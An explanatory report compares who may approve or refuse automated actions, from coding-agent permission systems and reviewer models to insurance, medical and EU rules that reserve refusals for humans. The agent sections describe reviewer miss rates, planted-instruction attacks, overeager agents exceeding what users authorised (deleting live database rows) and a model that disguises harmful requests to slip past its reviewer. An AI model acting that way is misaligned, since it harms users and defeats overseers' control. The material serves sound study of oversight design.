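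Meta says people will still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. It makes no such promise for complaints about single posts, and Article 20(6) doesn't apply outside the EU. If the model that reviews a complaint resembles the one that removed the post, it will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and appeals will rarely change the outcome.

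## Permission systems for AI agents

A database that an AI agent wrongly deletes may be lost permanently, unlike a wrongly removed post, which a platform can restore. The makers of coding agents therefore put their checks before the agent acts.

The language model in a coding agent writes requests, for example to edit a file or run a test, and the surrounding program determines whether to carry them out. Anthropic stresses that this program, not the model, enforces the permission rules in Claude Code. An instruction never to delete anything affects what the model tries to do, but the program will still carry out a deletion if its rules allow it.

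Four things can answer a request in Claude Code: a fixed rule, a script (the "hook" of earlier sections), a reviewer model or a person.

| What answers | Can it block the action? | What its approval does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Yes, if it is a deny rule | An allow rule skips the prompt unless a deny or ask rule also matches |
| Script | Yes | Skips the prompt, but deny and ask rules still apply |
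| Reviewer model | Yes | Lets the action run, if no deny or ask rule has already settled it |
| Person at a prompt | Yes | Lets the action run, but a deny rule blocks an action before any prompt appears |

### Deny, ask, allow

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. If a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command. To permit it, the developer has to narrow the deny rule.

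Programmers often chain several commands in one line. The line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed to, and a deny rule that matches any command blocks the whole line. If each command has an independent 90% chance of being on the allowed list, a line of five commands runs without a prompt 59% of the time.

The same principle holds when several scripts check one action. Anthropic explains that the most restrictive answer applies, so one "deny" overrides any number of "allow" answers.

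The preference for refusal also affects how the rules themselves are applied, following the old idea of fail-safe defaults. When a file is reachable through a link in another folder, a deny rule applies if it matches either the link or the file, but an allow rule must match both. When someone opens a project that another person wrote, the project's deny and ask rules take effect immediately because, according to Anthropic, they "only restrict". Its allow rules take effect only after the user confirms that they trust the folder.

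The one documented exception involves mods, which are extensions that users can install. Some mods answer permission requests after the scripts have run, and they can approve an action that a deny rule refuses. By default, the deny rule still holds if an administrator manages the machine's settings or the user has logged in with a Team or Enterprise account. Outside those cases, a person who installs such a mod gives its author a right to override in the permissive direction, which nothing else in the table has.

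Rules about shell commands match the text of a command, so Anthropic doesn't regard them as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox. OpenAI says the sandbox sets the technical limits, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask to cross them.

### Who may change the rules

A company administrator can set rules for Claude Code that developers cannot remove. Developers can add their own restrictions, and a denial at any level overrides permission at any other. In effect, they have a raise-only right over the administrator's deny rules. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own staff, with requirements that users cannot override (OpenAI, 2026). These include a network policy that permits expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

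Administrators and developers can both write instructions for Claude Code's reviewer model in ordinary language, and Claude Code combines the two sets. Anthropic warns that an exception added by a developer can override some of the organisation's instructions to block. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to write a deny rule, which applies before the request reaches the reviewer model, or add the action to the class that the reviewer must never approve.

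Many users have loosened their own rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. About 48% of users had given the agent almost unlimited permission in this way if the figures cover all users, and about 24% if they cover only those who wrote a rule. OpenAI found the same habit in a sizeable minority of its own staff. Frequent permission prompts probably contribute, since one broad rule gets rid of hundreds of them.

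### Reviewer models

Both companies now offer a reviewer model as an alternative to prompting the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, started as a research preview on one business plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic now lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan. Codex's version, Auto-review, is a setting that users or administrators turn on.

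| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions that no rule has settled, except reading files and editing the project's own files | Requests to act outside the sandbox, and some other actions that need approval |
| What it receives | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
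| What it doesn't receive | The agent's own explanations, and the results of its actions | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| What happens after a block | The agent gets a reason and looks for another way | The agent gets a reason, and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| What happens after repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the person gets prompts again | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, Codex stops the agent's current turn |

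The companies disagree about how much information the reviewer should get. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer both made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. Withholding the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

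With this restriction, if an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, Claude Code's reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The Codex reviewer could check, because it receives the results and can run read-only checks of its own, but it is more exposed to planted instructions. The two companies' published tests use different cases, so they don't show which choice leads to fewer errors overall. Anthropic's description of its restriction covers reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the reviewing.

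Auto mode sorts blocked actions into two classes. The user can clear an ordinary block, such as one on overwriting shared code, by specifically asking for that action. The reviewer is designed never to approve actions in the other class, whatever the user says. The only built-in entry in that class is data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but organisations can add more. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Codex's policy has a comparable class of denials that users can't override.

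Some decisions bypass the reviewer and go to a person. When Claude Code detects a command that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, it stops prompting and denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's servers return no verdict on it.

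### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's first published error rates come from a two-stage design. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. A second stage reasons about the actions that the first has flagged and can clear them. It never looks at actions that the first stage let through, so it has a lower-only right, and its effect on errors is what one would expect:

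| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the overeager cases are typical of dangerous ones, then in 100,000 actions the second stage removes about 8,100 needless blocks and adds about 10 misses. The second stage is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block often leads to only one retry. If a retry takes half a minute, 780 of them take six and a half hours, and a miss that deletes a production database could easily be worse than that.

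Another reason for Anthropic to avoid needless blocks is that after 20 blocks, a session goes back to prompting the person. With the first stage alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 safe actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer's hardest task is to judge whether a person has already given permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

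Later tests used stronger versions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks on auto mode. After Anthropic improved the reviewer in response, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept back. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. The miss rates from the three tests don't form a trend, because the earliest test used real overeager actions, Apollo's used attacks designed to find weaknesses, and the study with paid testers used commands that were clearly dangerous.

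OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In a sample of real traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% weren't necessarily mistakes by the reviewer, since users approve almost everything. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks of three kinds that used planted instructions. It caught 90.2% of attacks when all kinds were included, though the researchers often agreed with its assessment that the actions it allowed were not serious.

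Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model might describe a harmful request so that it looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They recommend other methods for handling such models, including monitoring their reasoning.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 attacks with planted instructions, each tried ten times. None of the attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference comes mostly from the models, not the reviewers. With no reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average, so auto mode could block very few additional attacks. Auto-review reduced the rate for OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%, a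 fall of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower its rate.

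### What is left for the person

With approval prompts, a person can veto each action that needs permission. A reviewer model takes over most of these decisions, and the person mainly hears about the actions it has refused. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
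| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user could have blocked any of the 720 requests. With Auto-review, the agent consults the user three times, each time about something the reviewer has already refused, and the user can accept the refusal or permit more. The user isn't asked about the 713 requests the reviewer approved, which include any dangerous action it missed. In this report's terms, the user now has something close to a lower-only right over the seven requests the reviewer refused.

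People lose much less real authority than formal authority, because most of them hardly used the veto. Anthropic's users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% reported in its earlier engineering article, and the paid testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. A person who answers three questions instead of 720 may also think harder about each one.

However, users face all three questions when the agent is stuck and they want the work finished, so they are under pressure to say yes. The most useful test would be to measure how often people overturn the reviewer's denials and how often they are right to do so. OpenAI monitors user overrides, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for them.

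Users can also refuse an action because they want the work done differently, not because they think it is too dangerous. In Claude Code, a user who rejects an action can attach a comment, and the agent continues with that guidance. If OpenAI's staff had rejected 3% of requests, as Claude Code's users do, they would have refused about 22 of the 720, three times as many as the reviewer did. This comparison is rough because the two groups use different products. Still, some of the refusals by Claude Code's users were probably about the direction of the work, and a reviewer that looks for danger does not replace those.

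Reviewing plans may be a better way to give direction, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. But approving a plan doesn't determine how the agent will carry it out, and by default the first approval option also turns on auto mode.

The person keeps several other powers:

- They can interrupt the agent. This can stop work but can't undo an action that has already run, and it requires someone to be watching.
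- They can write rules. An ask rule brings back the prompt for a chosen kind of action, such as publishing code, even in auto mode.
- They can change the mode and return to approving actions one at a time, unless an administrator has fixed the mode.

Of these, only interrupting responds to what the agent is doing at that moment. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupted it more often, particularly during complex tasks. They seem to have replaced some approvals with interruptions. The longest sessions in the study ran for more than 40 minutes without a stop, and few people watch a screen for that long.

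Whether a reviewer model increases or reduces oversight depends on what the user did before. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that turns off nearly all prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. For them, a reviewer adds a check. Anthropic concedes that switching to a reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

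### Delegation between agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. This could weaken the whole system if the sub-agent were able to do what its parent could not.

Codex largely prevents this through inheritance. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a sub-agent inherits the parent's sandbox policy and any approval choices the user made during the session. If it needs a new approval, the request goes to the user with a label showing which agent made it. If Codex can't ask anyone, the action fails and the parent receives an error. By default, sub-agents can't create further sub-agents.

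Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, deny rules in the user's settings apply to both the parent agent and its sub-agents, and that a sub-agent can run without permission prompts only if the parent already does. A parent in plan mode can't change files until the user approves its plan, and it can't avoid that review by handing the work to a sub-agent.

Within those limits, a sub-agent can have permissions that its parent lacks. If the parent must ask before every edit, the user can define a sub-agent that edits project files without asking. The user can also connect a sub-agent to outside tools that the parent can't reach. In both cases, the extra permission comes from the sub-agent's definition. A definition that comes with someone else's project can add tools only after the user has trusted the folder, and one that comes in a plugin can't add tools or set its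 own mode.

Inheritance can also remove protection. If a user turns off prompts in a Claude Code session, a sub-agent started from that session also runs without prompts, even if the user defined it to ask before each action. Claude Code applies the strictest rule when rules conflict, but here it applies the parent's looser mode. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may behave with fewer constraints than the main agent, and the inherited mode gives them full access to the system.

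A permission system's documentation may not match the software. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reports that sub-agents in one Claude Code feature inherited the session's approval mode, although they were documented as always running in a restricted mode that allows only limited file editing without approval. A user who relied on the documentation could have given sub-agents much more freedom than intended.

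Delegation also creates a problem for a reviewer model that judges actions by what the user asked for. A sub-agent receives its task from the parent, in the place where the user's message would normally be, so everything in the task looks authorised. In auto mode, the reviewer therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts and can block it. It also checks each action, and checks the sub-agent's work at the end in case planted instructions have taken control of it. This last check can only add a warning to the report that the parent receives, because the sub-agent has already acted and discarding the report wouldn't undo its actions.

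### Requests for caution and requests for freedom

Auto mode lets a user restrict the agent with a few general words but requires precise ones to loosen a restriction. If the user says "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't publish its code, the reviewer blocks every attempt until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But if the user says "you can force-push", meaning that the agent may overwrite published code, the block on force-pushing stays in place. The user has to name the specific branch of the code, and the approval normally covers one action.

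The companies train a similar preference into the models themselves. In its constitution for Claude, a description of how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. For example, a message may claim to come from the business that deployed Claude when it could have come from the user. Claude should be wary of a request in that message for more freedom than a user would get, but it can follow a request for more caution because it would do so for a user anyway.

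OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text in web pages, files and tool results has no authority by default. The ranking has a one-sided effect, because users can't lift a restriction set by OpenAI or the developer but can usually ask for more caution without contradicting either.

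The usual justification is that a false claim of authority does more damage when it loosens the restrictions on an agent than when it tightens them. This is true of most requests, but a planted instruction to stop work as a precaution could halt the repair of a hospital's computers during an outage. As with risk scores, the cautious direction depends on whom a mistake would harm.

Trained preferences are also less dependable than rules enforced by the surrounding program. An instruction given in conversation can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, and the reviewer then no longer has access to it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which applies regardless of any model's context or judgment.

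## Laws and case reports on who may refuse

Laws on insurance and medical care tend to let software approve a request but require a person to make or review a refusal. A coding agent's permission system, by contrast, gives software wide freedom to refuse an action and much less to allow one.

### Germany's exception for granted requests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its wording covers favourable and unfavourable decisions alike. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

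Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act adds an exception for insurance. According to the English version in DATUREX's *§ 37 BDSG*, an insurer may leave a decision entirely to software if the decision grants the request. For example, a car accident victim might claim €2,000 from the other driver's insurer. The victim has no contract with that insurer, so the contract exception is little help, but section 37 lets the software pay the €2,000 at once. If the software would pay only €1,500, the section 37 exception does not apply.

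The section also lets software refuse payment, but only when it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment. If a patient submits a €500 bill and the rules allow €430, the software may refuse the other €70. The insurer must then offer safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, according to the translation in activeMind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. DATUREX notes that the insurer must also tell the patient about these rights. German legislators probably accepted such refusals because a fixed price list leaves little room for judgement.

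Section 54 of the same act, which covers police and criminal justice, sets a rule that depends partly on whether a decision goes against the person. According to DATUREX's *§ 54 BDSG*, a solely automated decision needs specific legal authority if it has an "adverse legal effect" or significantly affects the person. The act's January 2025 amendment changed neither section.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* reads "solely" to mean that no relevant human decision comes between the software and the outcome, so a purely formal step would not count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Thomas Helbing's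 *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that the court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if what the lender does depends decisively on it. The court therefore considered real as well as formal authority.

German insurers consider Article 22 too strict. Their trade association, GDV, argues in *Evaluation of the General Data Protection Regulation* for replacing the ban with transparency and more information for customers who ask for it. The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, opposes the change because it would move away from the general ban. The proposal would matter most for refusals, since section 37 already lets German insurers automate full grants.

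### Reserving denials for clinicians

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. State legislators have begun to limit insurers' use of software to refuse that approval. California did so in 2024, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four more states passed such bills in 2025.

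California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) states that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny or modify a request on those grounds. The act does not similarly restrict who may approve a request, and it refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" in general. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals, but it refers back to the rule about denials, so legislators probably meant only those.

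Other states chose different wording, and small differences affect how much the software may contribute to a refusal. An early draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have stopped insurers' reviewers from using software even to suggest a denial. The final act bars software only from making one "wholly or partly". It is unclear whether software has partly made a denial when a doctor adopts its suggestion. Legislators removed the ban on suggestions, which implies that they wanted to allow them, but a patient's lawyer could argue that "partly" still covers this case.

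Arizona's bill changed even more. The version the state House passed would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The enacted text, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), doesn't mention AI. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This applies whether a junior employee or a model drafted the denial.

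The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and the ban is not limited to medical necessity. The bill also makes insurers report whether they used software "in making the adverse decision", so the legislators evidently expected software to contribute to denials that a person then issues. Gordon Feinblatt's *Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS* confirms that the enacted law kept the ban.

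Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table gives the rule on refusals in eight states as of early December 2026.

| State | Rule on refusals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |
| Maryland | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | In force since October 2025 |
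| Texas | Software may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Applies to plans issued or renewed since January 2026 |
| Washington | Software may not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care | In force since June 2026 |
| Arizona | The medical director must individually review each medical denial | In force since July 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade | In force since July 2026 |
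| Colorado | A qualified professional must review a medical denial before the insurer issues it | Starts January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve a denial | Starts January 2027 |

A "sole basis" rule is the easiest to satisfy, since any human contribution may be enough. Arizona's law, as written, is stricter because it requires independent judgement. Oklahoma legislators considered a bill that would have required human review but not necessarily independent judgement, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

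These laws leave out many patients. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most workers with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. Almost all the state laws concern medical necessity, so they may still allow an insurer's software to refuse a treatment because the policy excludes it. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, but KFF says it is unclear whether these laws would be included.

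### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, adopted a similar rule in its WISeR pilot, which started in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies review requests for a short list of procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as electrical nerve stimulation. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that a human clinician must review every "non-affirmation", meaning a refusal to approve a procedure in advance. The agency aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

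The companies' pay, however, encourages refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that they earn a share of the savings from refusals and nothing for an approval. They lose the payment if the doctor gets the refusal overturned, and less accurate companies earn less. Suppose a company would earn $500 for each refusal and wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors get 40 of those overturned, the company still earns $30,000 from the other 60 unless an audit catches them. Recovering payments after successful appeals deters only the mistakes that someone contests, so audits have to deter the rest.

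Patients rarely contest refusals elsewhere in American insurance. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) quotes a state senator as saying that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. Doctors may contest more refusals under WISeR because they can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

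Before the pilot began, Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* noted that the agency had not yet explained how much human review "clinical review" required. A clinician might satisfy the rule by reading only the software's summary and not the file.

Early reports on the pilot are unfavourable. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape. EFF sued for records of the pilot, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of them as evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Because that interpretation comes from an organisation that sued over the pilot, the agency's own letters are stronger evidence. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare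 Savings* (Hanson, 2026), the letters show that between January and March the agency challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

None of these records gives the share of refusals that were wrong, but they do show a gap in the rule that a clinician must review each refusal. The rule doesn't help a patient whose request is stuck in a backlog, because the request hasn't been refused. WISeR has a separate 72-hour limit for most responses, and a backlog breaks that limit.

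The pilot continues despite opposition in Congress. In June 2026, a House committee voted for a step toward blocking it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. For most of these systems, those powers apply equally to a grant and a refusal. Overseers must also be able to stop the system.

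The power to override in either direction is hard to reconcile with raise-only rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as an AI system under the Act, a Spanish officer who may not lower an "extreme" rating lacks a power that Article 14 describes. The wording does not settle whether this restriction is allowed, because the article requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the ministry could argue that the restriction is proportionate when a mistake may lead to a woman's death.

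Article 14 does favour inaction for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under its two-person rule, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, of which 50 are correct, and each verifier confirms 90% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones. One verifier would confirm 45 correct matches and 95 false ones. Two verifiers who err independently would both confirm about 40 correct matches and 10 false ones. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a close lookalike will tend to fool both. The Act's requirement that they verify "separately" helps keep one from copying the other's mistake. The Act lets EU or national law waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do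 the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that a regulation in force since July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as policing, employment and credit. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, although in the original Act that date was a final deadline for systems already on the market.

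### Signing without reading

A legal text can establish who must sign a refusal, but not whether that person reads the file. Individual cases can show that a rule failed, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails because journalists and lawyers look for bad examples.

KFF Health News mentions ProPublica's reporting on insurers that used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little human review. The best-known example is the PxDx system at Cigna, a large American insurer. In 2023 ProPublica reported that PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. The system approved matching claims automatically and sent the rest to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal records ProPublica cited, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

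At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Cigna said that the press had mischaracterised the system, which it described as a simple way to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive services. It also said that the reviews did not stop anyone's care because they took place after treatment, but a denial could still leave the patient with the bill.

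In PxDx, software approved claims and a doctor issued the denials, which is the structure the new state laws require. California had reserved medical denials for clinicians even before its 2024 act. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors formally decided every denial but had almost no real authority. Green described this danger, in which a nominal human decision makes a faulty process look acceptable.

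The litigation over nH Predict raises a different problem, pressure on staff to agree with software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to predict how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, staff could have offset a longer stay only by sending another patient home earlier than predicted.

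UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. KFF reported in May 2026 that lawsuits over the use of algorithms in denials were still pending.

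The families also alleged that more than 90% of the contested denials were reversed on appeal. As with complaints about moderation, this figure is not the tool's error rate, because patients choose which denials to contest.

KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without judging in each case whether the care was necessary. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients whose claims had been improperly denied. A settlement is stronger evidence than a complaint alone, though companies also settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

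Some of the state laws make bulk signing harder. In California, a written denial to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it, so someone who signed thousands of denials a week would soon get more calls than they could answer. Arizona no longer requires the medical director to physically sign each denial of prior authorization, but insurers must still record who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. A better test of whether clinicians review anything is the share of requests that they approve after the software has declined to. If that share is close to zero, an independent check of a random sample would show whether the software is nearly perfect or the clinicians are not reading the files.

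### Explaining only disagreement

An organisation can steer its staff towards accepting a tool's recommendations while still allowing them to reject them. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should do in immigration enforcement cases. In 2024, The Guardian reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason. The Home Office said that a person remained responsible for every decision.

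Suppose an official handles 50 cases a day, disagrees with the tool in 10 of them and needs six minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all 10 takes an extra hour, which the official could otherwise use to clear more cases or finish earlier. If managers count completed cases, clearing more also makes the official look more productive. Some of the 10 disagreements will be mild, and the official will probably drop those first. The records will then show a high rate of agreement, which managers may mistake for evidence that the tool is accurate.

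In Allegheny County, a supervisor's approval was needed only to screen out high-scoring calls. Under the IPIC rule, an official has to justify departing from the tool's recommendation, whether it is to enforce or to take no action. Whether the rule makes enforcement harsher overall therefore depends on what the tool recommends. Similarly, removing the recommendation to release changed the American immigration detention tool, even though officers kept the same right to override it.

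Written reasons for rejections help developers find the tool's mistakes. The Home Office could keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances. If it sampled one acceptance in five, the official who accepts all 50 recommendations would write 10 explanations, as many as the 10 disagreements require. If officials had to explain every acceptance, they would probably use a stock phrase.

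Public evidence about IPIC does not show how often officials reject its recommendations, or how often they are right to do so. The documents describe a procedure, and its effect on decisions is predicted from the time the procedure takes.

### The case for letting software only grant

The arrangement speeds up approval for patients whose requests clearly meet the criteria, who gain nothing from waiting for a clinician to confirm that. It also makes the institution that chose the software the first to lose from its mistakes. An insurer that pays a claim it could have refused loses its own money, has the records to discover the mistake and can correct the software. A patient whom software wrongly refuses has to notice the mistake, understand the reason and appeal while ill.

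That argument weakens when a grant can hurt someone. Medicare's stated reasons for WISeR include protecting patients from unnecessary procedures that cause pain, bleeding or infection, and by that reasoning an automatic approval can injure the patient. A wrongly granted gun licence or visa can harm people who were never part of the application. Grant-only automation is easier to defend for payments, where the institution can absorb the loss, than for decisions where the harm is physical or irreversible.

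A ban on automatic refusals also does not require any automatic approvals. An insurer worried about overpaying can comply by setting its software to approve only the safest 10% of requests and pass the other 90% to staff, so most patients wait as long as before.

Difficult requests may even wait longer when software approves the routine ones. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 800 are routine and take a clinician three minutes each, and the other 200 take 18 minutes each. The routine requests take 2,400 minutes in total and the difficult ones 3,600. If software approves all the routine requests, it removes 80% of the requests but only 40% of the work. If the insurer then cuts its clinicians' hours by 80%, they have 1,200 minutes a day for 3,600 minutes of work. They can decide about 67 difficult requests a day, so the backlog grows by about 133 a day.

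The insurer's average response time could still look excellent, since 800 of every 1,000 applicants get an immediate answer. The people in the backlog are those with unusual conditions or incomplete records, and clinicians who are short of time have more reason to sign refusals without reading them. Regulators can counter this by requiring insurers to report waiting times separately for requests that software did not approve, and by limiting those waits. California's act already limits them to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, counted from when the insurer has the information it needs.
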